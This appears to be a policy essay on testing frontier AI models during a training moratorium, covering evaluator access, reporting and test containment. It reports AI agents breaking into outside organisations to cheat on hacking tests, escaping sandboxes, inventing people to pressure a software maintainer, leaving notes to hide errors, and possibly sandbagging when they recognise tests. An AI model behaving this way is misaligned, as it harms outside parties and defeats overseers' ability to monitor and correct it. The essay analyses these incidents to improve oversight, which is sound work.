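| Internal weights (the parameters) | Possible signs that the model recognises a test or is holding back | The whole model, permanently |
| Reasoning records | How the model reached an answer or chose an action | Examples on which a rival could train |
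| Company documents and staff | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model | Trade secrets and plans |

The ordinary interface is the weakest basis for a capability test, because the model may refuse, as gpt-oss did. Testers can measure most of what an existing model can do with a version that doesn't refuse, but they also need to fine-tune it to learn what someone who stole the model could make it do.

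An evaluator can have a model fine-tuned without receiving its parameters. The evaluator sends training examples to the company, which trains a copy on its own servers and lets the evaluator question it. This removes the risk that the evaluator will lose the parameters, but the company learns exactly what the evaluator is looking for. That matters during a pause because a company that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them or refuse them.

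Records from training can expose problems that no test of the finished model would show. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An outsider who first got access to the model at release would have had to guess that this had happened. Reasoning records also help explain why a model failed a test.

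Even complete access to a model does not include access to the system it runs in. Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that has tested unreleased models from several developers. He told CNBC that outside tests can show whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, testers may also need its instructions, tools and permissions, the controls around it, and logs of what it tried to do.

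The parameters need the most protection because nobody can take them back once they leak. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive, and whoever had the drive could run, retrain and copy the model indefinitely. The safest way to let evaluators study them is to have the evaluators work where the model is kept. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, argues that working inside the company permits both deeper assessments and stronger security. The drawback is that the company can watch the evaluators work.

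A sensible exemption would give evaluators only the access they need to answer their question. Most hacking tests need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a record of its reasoning and enough computing power, but not the model's parameters or the company's plans. If a model does badly and the reasoning records can't explain why, the evaluator should be able to request more access, and the regulator should decide whether to grant it. Under OpenAI's pilots, the company largely makes that decision, even though it has the most reason to withhold information.

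### Which powers would survive a halt in training

Legislators and officials designed many of today's testing arrangements for companies that keep releasing models. If training stopped, some would have no new models to test.

The US government's testing agreements of May 2026 could still cover existing models. But an agreement depends on both sides wanting it, and a developer with no upcoming launch would have less reason to cooperate. OpenAI's pilots are partly a response to another commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the pilots support its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That promise concerns safety controls, which a company needs for as long as it runs its models.

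The European Commission has firmer powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also restrict a model or order it off the market. These powers don't depend on new training, so the Commission could use a pause to test the models Europeans already use. The rules generally don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, because it has not put them on the European market, though these may be the most important models to test during a pause.

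Whether American state measures would continue depends on what triggers them. Illinois's audits would continue if they are due at fixed intervals, but an audit tied to a release would stop when releases did. California's registry of auditors could help a regulator find qualified people, but registration doesn't give auditors a right to see a model.

Amodei's principles have a similar gap. According to ПРАЙМ, he would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. During a long pause, neither might happen for years, while better tools and prompts could keep making the old models more capable. A pause law should therefore require new tests at regular intervals, regardless of what the developer does.

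### Who sees the results

Publishing evaluation results lets people outside the companies judge whether a pause is still justified, but it can also help competitors. In its review of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Boise State Public Radio reports that this raised concern about how close the companies are to AI that builds its own successors. The same review could lead a rival to use more AI in its own research.

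The danger of helping rivals by publishing a model's score is easy to exaggerate once the model is released, because rivals can buy access and run their own tests. Legislators and voters can't, so keeping the score secret mostly harms the people who are supposed to oversee the companies. The case for secrecy is stronger for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and strongest for training methods. A competitor can learn from a score that something is possible, but a description of the training that produced it may save the competitor months of work. A pause wouldn't remove that advantage, because a company could keep the method until the pause ended and a country outside the agreement could use it at once.

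Evaluators could publish their conclusions, the kind of test they ran, the access they had and what they were unable to check. They would give the rest to the regulator, including the elicitation methods and any details that might help someone build a weapon. If a new prompting method made existing models more dangerous, the regulator would have to warn every company running an affected model, preferably describing the method no more fully than necessary.

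OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows how hard it is to draw the boundary. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz reprints, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude.

Apollo Research faces an extra restriction on publishing what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the evaluators could establish it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. This right is useful, but readers would know only that something was missing. A regulator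 overseeing a pause would need the unredacted report.

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for escalating urgent concerns. Quarterly reports would suit most capability findings, but a forbidden training run might be over before the next report came out, so an evaluator who discovered one should be able to report it to the regulator without asking the company first.

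Companies might also want to share results with each other, particularly if they had agreed to stop when any of their models became too dangerous. Antitrust law makes this risky, because competitors generally may not agree to hold back products or limit output, and detailed test results can show a rival what a company is about to sell. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, names antitrust as an obstacle to several developers pausing together. Amodei likewise says in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

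*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme. In the first, developers pause only because of public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests all the developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

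A shared auditor would solve only part of the antitrust problem. The companies would no longer need to see each other's results, but they would still have agreed with their competitors to stop work. A legal duty to pause is safer for them, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a private deal. Each company could send its results to the regulator, which would tell the others that a model had failed and what they now had to do, without sharing the scores.

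## Preventing harm from the tests themselves

Tests of hacking ability usually need a model with its safeguards switched off. In July and August 2026, companies and a government institute disclosed that models in such tests had attacked or deceived people outside the tests. The illustrative clause lets anyone run a lawfully trained model for a test, with any tools. Because some tests can harm outsiders, the clause also needs conditions on how evaluators run tests.

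### The incidents

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and believed it had cut both off from the internet. But from 8 July, some of the agents (copies of a model that work through a task with software tools) were online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

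The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents had found a cheat for the whole test within four hours. By then the scores no longer measured what OpenAI wanted to know, and the break-in was better evidence of the models' ability.

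OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, while the models' instructions said they had no access. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar breach in August by a model it was developing, also after an outside tester's mistake.

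The UK institute, AISI, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed suspicious traffic and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

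### What the rates show about ordinary testing

AISI's figures are the most useful of the three because it published the number of runs that went as planned.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rate was 8% overall and 21% for Mythos 5, but neither figure estimates how often an ordinary test goes wrong. Every run attempted the same kind of hacking challenge with internet access. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. Some runs also affected later ones, because agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions.

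Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no safeguards attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, but it doesn't fully explain them, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The five other models didn't misbehave, though they may have been too weak to try.

The Hugging Face figures are even less suitable as a rate. Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but the 1,200 includes only agents that used the message board, which excludes any that never found it.

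Most capability tests carry much less risk than these. A model that answers written questions about virology, with no tools or network access, can't attack anyone. Tools and network access affect the risk more than the subject of the test does. In September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training task that only required it to find information about a blogger. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

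Even rare incidents can add up, since developers run these tests thousands of times. If one run in 1,000 went wrong, 10,000 runs would produce about ten incidents. A short trial would probably show no incidents at that rate. The 44 clean runs in AISI's test are compatible with a true rate of more than 6%.

### How the companies suspended their own tests

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the suspension on 31 August, the day Anthropic described it. Both kinds of test had resumed by then, and Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new safety practices. Anthropic's description of the suspension did not mention evaluations in other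 fields, such as biology.

OpenAI suspended tests twice. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use internet tools, then approved jobs to restart one by one. While its largest planned training run was on hold in August, it continued smaller evaluations because it needed their results to decide whether the run was safe to start.

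The second suspension followed the incident on 20 September, in which the agent sent 18 questions to an outside chatbot after confirming that the connection worked. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

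Weaker models were therefore exempt, but it is unclear whether written tests of the strongest models were too. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, evaluators could still ask those models written questions, but if it applies only to inference, all evaluation of them had to stop. A law should be explicit about this, because written tests are the safest kind and the easiest to continue.

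The terms of OpenAI's pause on running agents with tools made no exception for security testing, but OpenAI needed one to meet its own condition for ending the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which required running agents with tools. The tests were worthwhile. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet through flaws that it then repaired.

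OpenAI ended its pause after 11 days, resuming training and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use its models throughout the pause. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

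### Simulated or live networks

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, as the agent had tried to do with the real project in July. Because the targets were simulated, AISI could let the attack continue to the end, whereas the July test had depended on a stranger to stop it.

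Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but some of that difference may reflect skill rather than willingness to attack. AISI counted completed attacks, and a better hacker will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* has more direct evidence of how Astra behaves. It reports that the model created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without getting it.

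OpenAI's system card concludes that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's safety overview also found Astra much less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and workplace tasks. These results and AISI's could both be right, because AISI gave the models a hacking challenge with OpenAI's hacking safeguards off, whereas OpenAI's findings largely concern ordinary work. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's results would have underestimated what the model might do in a hacking test.

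Simulated tests are less realistic. A model may recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently, and the success of a simulated fraud depends on how gullible the testers make its victims. But harmful behaviour in a simulation still deserves attention. In July, Anthropic's models were told that their surroundings were simulated, and the company suspects that they explained away signs of the real internet to keep believing this. A model that attacks in a simulation because it thinks nobody is real could also mistake real people for simulated ones after release.

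Simulation should therefore be the default for any test in which a model can attack something. AISI now requires a justification for internet access. Some tests may need it, such as those that measure whether a model can find and use new tools online, but evaluators can often download the tools beforehand or allow connections to only a short list of sites. Evaluators also have to check that a sealed network is sealed, because OpenAI wrongly believed that its own was.

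### Safeguards, monitors and the order of tests

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Testing this way is much safer, but it measures the product customers use, and someone who stole the model could remove those instructions and software.

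Evaluators have to switch off controls that block hacking in general to measure a model's hacking ability, but they can keep most of the safety by leaving on controls that detect when the model leaves the permitted targets. Anthropic has built a monitor of this second kind. When a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The evaluators don't learn how far the model would have gone, which is a small loss if they only wanted to know whether it could solve the task.

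OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way in July, but not these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so this is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one, which may look different. Monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A regulator that limits evaluators' computing power should exclude monitoring from the limit, so that evaluators can't free up computing power by monitoring less.

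Evaluators can also reduce the danger by starting with the safest test that might answer their question. For a model with unknown hacking ability, a sensible order would be:

1. Ask it written questions, without tools.
2. Give it tools in a sealed simulation, with the customer's safeguards on.
3. Have it try to escape from the test environment, inside a second sealed environment and under close supervision.
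4. Switch off the hacking safeguards and run the full test in the environment that held.
5. Allow limited internet access, if the earlier tests can't answer the question.

The third step comes from Anthropic's practices for outside testers. Anthropic recommends doing it at length before a large series of runs. It resembles the mouse-virus experiment at the highest level of containment, but an AI model, unlike a virus, might look for a way out.

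Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents are more likely to go beyond their instructions when stuck. But a task without a permitted solution can be a good way to test whether a model stops when it should. Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release checks, and it has since added a deliberately unsolvable hacking task. Evaluators should use such tasks only on purpose and in a sealed simulation.

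The wording of the instructions matters too. AISI had listed permitted and forbidden networks but, according to OpenAI's account of the incident, had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, which may be false.

### Stopping a test and reporting what happened

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack two weeks before it happened. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation that was using the unauthorised message board. The staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found a serious compromise of its systems and shut down the affected service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

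Under OpenAI's newer rule, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In the September incident, an early test of OpenAI's response, the training run failed to stop automatically. This left people unsure whether they should stop it, and they did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but the agents had by then been active for up to three days. An exemption should require tests to stop automatically when a model leaves its permitted scope and to restart only with a person's approval, so that staff who doubt an alarm can investigate while the test is stopped.

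Somebody other than the tester should also investigate serious incidents. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the June alert and the decision to let the test continue. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects that to take weeks or months, so the regulator would need a short factual report first. Embedded evaluators could start sooner because they would already have access.

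Anthropic found its breaches only after it read about OpenAI's, which is a good reason to require testers to report incidents quickly and warn others who run similar tests. Companies may delay disclosure if it is voluntary. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a separate incident that OpenAI did not disclose while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. New York's law exempts some deception in tests from its reporting duty. Under a pause, any such exemption should end as soon as a test affects someone outside the test.

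A test can also produce dangerous knowledge without any accident. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software while attempting the test challenges. Criminals could use such flaws before the software's makers repair them, so the exemption should require testers to report flaws privately to the makers and keep the details secret until a repair is available.

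### When to suspend evaluation

Suspending a test lowers the risk most when the test is the main way the model could do harm. This was true of the research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had never planned to release it, and locked away its parameters after the attack. Further tests could be postponed because nobody was using the model.

If evaluators stop testing a model that people are using, its dangers continue and evaluators learn nothing more about them. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. After investigating further, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold for critical capabilities. If OpenAI had stopped all evaluation after the July attack, its staff might have continued to use Astra under weaker controls.

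A regulator who suspends a test should therefore check how else people are using the model. If it is too dangerous to run in a sealed simulation, employees shouldn't be using it with the same tools and fewer restrictions. OpenAI's September pause was sensible because it stopped training and internal use along with evaluation. It was reasonable to let customers keep using a version with safeguards for those 11 days. Over a moratorium of several years, however, new tools would change what that version could do, and with tests suspended, nobody would be measuring the change.

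Anthropic's suspension was narrower, but its internal hacking tests stopped only briefly, so for part of the suspension the company was apparently the only organisation that could check the hacking ability of its unreleased models. A better rule would suspend internal and external tests on the same terms and let each tester resume once its environment passes inspection.

A suspension of testing should name the model and the kind of test, and should not cover written tests. It should expressly allow the security testing needed to lift the suspension. The developer should not decide whether the repairs are good enough. The regulator should have to justify the suspension again every month while anyone is using the model.

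## Using test results to extend, adjust or end a pause

Once evaluators have a result, somebody has to decide whether it justifies extending the moratorium, changing its limits or lifting it. Most proposals describe the tests in much more detail than this decision.

### From a failed test to a restart

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published one of the earliest detailed plans, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Under their scheme, which has no general ban, developers keep working until a model fails a test, and each failure starts a new pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

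1. **Test.** Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. **Pause individually.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it, including any fine-tuning. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. **Pause together.** Other developers learn of the failure from the developer, an auditor or a regulator, and pause work on their own similar models.
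4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. **Resume.** Developers restart only when they have reached a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett don't say what score counts as a failure or which models count as similar. Without a definition of "similar", disputes would start as soon as a model failed. A rival could argue that its own model, though the same size, wasn't similar because it had different training data, while a cautious regulator could stop almost every frontier model. Giving the rivals' models the same test would settle many of these disputes, though not for models still in training.

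The threshold for resuming may need to be stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests, because by then the developer knows which test the model failed and could train it to pass that one.

Testing continues during the investigation, and so does some training. Step 2 stops all fine-tuning of the failed model, but step 4 uses fine-tuning to make it safer, so step 4 has to be an exception. The exception is hard to limit because some safety methods also make a model more capable, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting the data and computing power for such work and capping how much capability it may add. Enforcing that cap would require a capability test before and after each round of safety training.

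The illustrative clause covers only finding out what a model can do, so it would not permit this work. A pause that banned post-training would need a second exemption for repairing models.

Developers could also improve their methods on small models during a pause, then apply them to a large model when the pause ended. The resulting model might be far more capable than anyone expected. Raising the training limit in steps, with new tests at each step, would reduce this risk.

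### Legal and practical obstacles

The antitrust risk in step 3 arises under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could reduce the risk by each promising to pause without discussing it with the others. But each company could then choose its own trigger and drop the promise when keeping it became expensive.

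A contract would be firmer, but a company could still break it and pay the damages. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue, so that a large developer couldn't treat it as a minor expense.

The regulator also has to know that the model people use is the one evaluators tested. In 2023 outside auditors tested a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one OpenAI released. One remedy is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that in practice changes if any of them does. The auditor records the hash, and the company that supplies the computing power later checks that the model in use has the same one. Even a harmless update to the parameters would change the hash, so the rules must specify which updates require a new test. Adding new tools or prompts would not change the hash, so this check would not detect them.

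Companies could manipulate the results in either direction. A developer could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, though this is harder if evaluators keep their questions secret. A company could also falsely report a danger, either to hold back its rivals or to catch up with them. A regulator should therefore have someone independent repeat any failed test, and keep the pause in force in the meantime.

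### Conditions for lifting restrictions

Tests have a narrower role in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, where the technical body uses them to help revise thresholds. For example, if better methods let developers get more capability out of 10²⁴ FLOP, tests could show this and the training limit could come down.

Lifting the restrictions would depend on broader conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes three: expert agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. A capability test could help show what the misuse controls must stop, but it would help little in judging the other two conditions.

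Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Negotiators of an AI pause would therefore have to invent most of the conditions for ending it. Finke grades several candidates on accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability, which is how easily governments could agree that it had been met.

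| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers can prepare to speed up when it ends |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Weak evidence about stronger models; someone could cause an incident to prolong the pause |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
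| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how to measure this |

The last condition could include a capability test, but developers would want a high score on it. One version would require a system that exceeds a set level of capability and produces no harmful output when skilled people attack it. Without the capability requirement, a developer could meet the condition with a model too weak to do anything dangerous or useful.

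Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

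Under this plan, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the pause. The American pause on virus research had the opposite default, because it lasted until officials finished a new policy. That default is safer when a mistake can't be reversed, but governments may refuse to sign an agreement that another country could prolong indefinitely.

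### One limit and three scores

Agreements could also restrict models directly by what they can do. For example, a rule could require developers to stop work on any model with a 50% time horizon above a set limit, such as 24 hours for illustration. METR calculated three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat attempts where the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Under a 24-hour limit |
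|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | Work continues |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | Work stops |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Work stops |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether work stops. The scoring rule matters more here than the errors METR found in its human completion times. Even a 60% cut, the largest correction METR considered possible, would reduce 71 hours to about 28, which is still above the limit.

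None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants to know whether the model will do the work as asked. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success can overestimate it, although some cheating takes skill, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is misleading if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier.

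A regulator should fix the scoring rule before anyone runs the test, or the developer will argue for whichever rule lets work continue. If different rules give different verdicts, the limit should apply until evaluators have closed the loopholes in the affected tasks and rerun them. A 24-hour limit is above METR's 16-hour ceiling, so the regulator would need longer tasks before adopting one.

### Why a low score proves little

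A high score on a sound test can by itself justify extending a pause, but a low score is much weaker grounds for ending one.

A test may miss a capability because the testers didn't try hard enough. Finke describes a trial in which people tried to make a protected AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases. In about 3,000 hours of trying, none of them succeeded in all ten. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The trial tested a safeguard, but capability tests have the same weakness.

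The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one experimental training run in 2025, the measured rate of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything, but it could distort the result considerably. If a model could complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately failed the 20.6% of attempts in which it recognised the test, it would score about 48% and pass a test with a limit of 50%.

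Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, but he thinks this check is becoming less reliable too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives his reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, which gives them an incentive to make the reasoning look good. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

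Finally, the tests may miss a dangerous capability. Pachocki expects OpenAI's next advances in training to bring new "transformative" capabilities. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI doesn't know what these will be and may not be testing for them. A model could score low on every existing test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure.

### Deciding on weak evidence

A safety margin can compensate for some of these errors. If a horizon of 24 hours is dangerous and tests might show only half a model's true horizon, the limit should be 12 hours. By the strictest scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would be 42 minutes below that limit. A margin also stops some harmless models, and it works only if evaluators know roughly how large their errors are. They may not know this if a model fails on purpose, because it could score far below its real ability.

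Several kinds of evidence are more useful than one if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could deliberately do badly on three different sets of hacking tasks, so agreement between those scores would not be very reassuring. Evaluators could also train a copy of the model to perform dangerous tasks as well as it can, have experts question the model, and examine records of its training and everyday use. If all of these suggest that the model is weak, that conclusion is better supported than it would be by any single score.

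Test results will often be inconclusive, and whether work can resume then depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove danger, a low score lets work resume. If the developer must prove safety, it needs a low score and evidence that the testers made a serious effort, that the model did not deliberately underperform and that the tasks covered the hazard. This is a reasonable requirement because developers have the best access to the relevant records.

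Developers could present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training continues. Two months later, Pachocki called for shared standards for red-teaming safety cases (searching them for flaws) before anyone first uses a model.

A safety case for further training, unlike one for release, concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rely partly on forecasts. A developer could limit each case to the training needed to reach the next saved snapshot. Evaluators would test that snapshot before training went any further, so each forecast would cover only a short stretch of training.

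A regulator could make a temporary pause permanent by always asking for more proof. To prevent this, the regulator should state in advance which claims a developer has to support and what evidence would be enough. It could add a claim if a new hazard appeared, but should have to explain why publicly.

### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra and delaying Anthropic's next model

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September 2026 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision therefore relied on how the model tended to behave. A capability limit might not have stopped the rollout, since a model can be weak enough to meet the limit and still ignore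 its instructions. A regulator using the same measurement would have to decide how many unauthorised actions are too many, and in what kind of test.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to improve both before starting. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

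This decision didn't depend on a capability score either, and smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up for part of the lost time. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a model for a moratorium. Anthropic has used more definite conditions for its own staff. Axios reported that when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the summer, each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. Anthropic could publish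 similar criteria for starting a training run, leaving out details that would help a thief, and let its embedded evaluators confirm that it had met them.

Amodei still considers a pause on AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to slow development instead. He would prefer a law that forbids companies to train or deploy models above capability levels set by a government agency unless they have adequate safeguards. He also proposes that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, with an exception for safety work.

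A waiting period gives evaluators time to test a model before developers use it to help build the next one, and it doesn't take a failed test to start it. But 14 days would barely cover one of METR's time-horizon measurements, which take at least one or two weeks, and even 90 days is shorter than the biology trial with novices.

Other critics think all these delays are far too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. On that view, six weeks of better security might be worthwhile, but a regulator would learn very little from it about whether superintelligence could be safe.

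### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal gives no number for any limit. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

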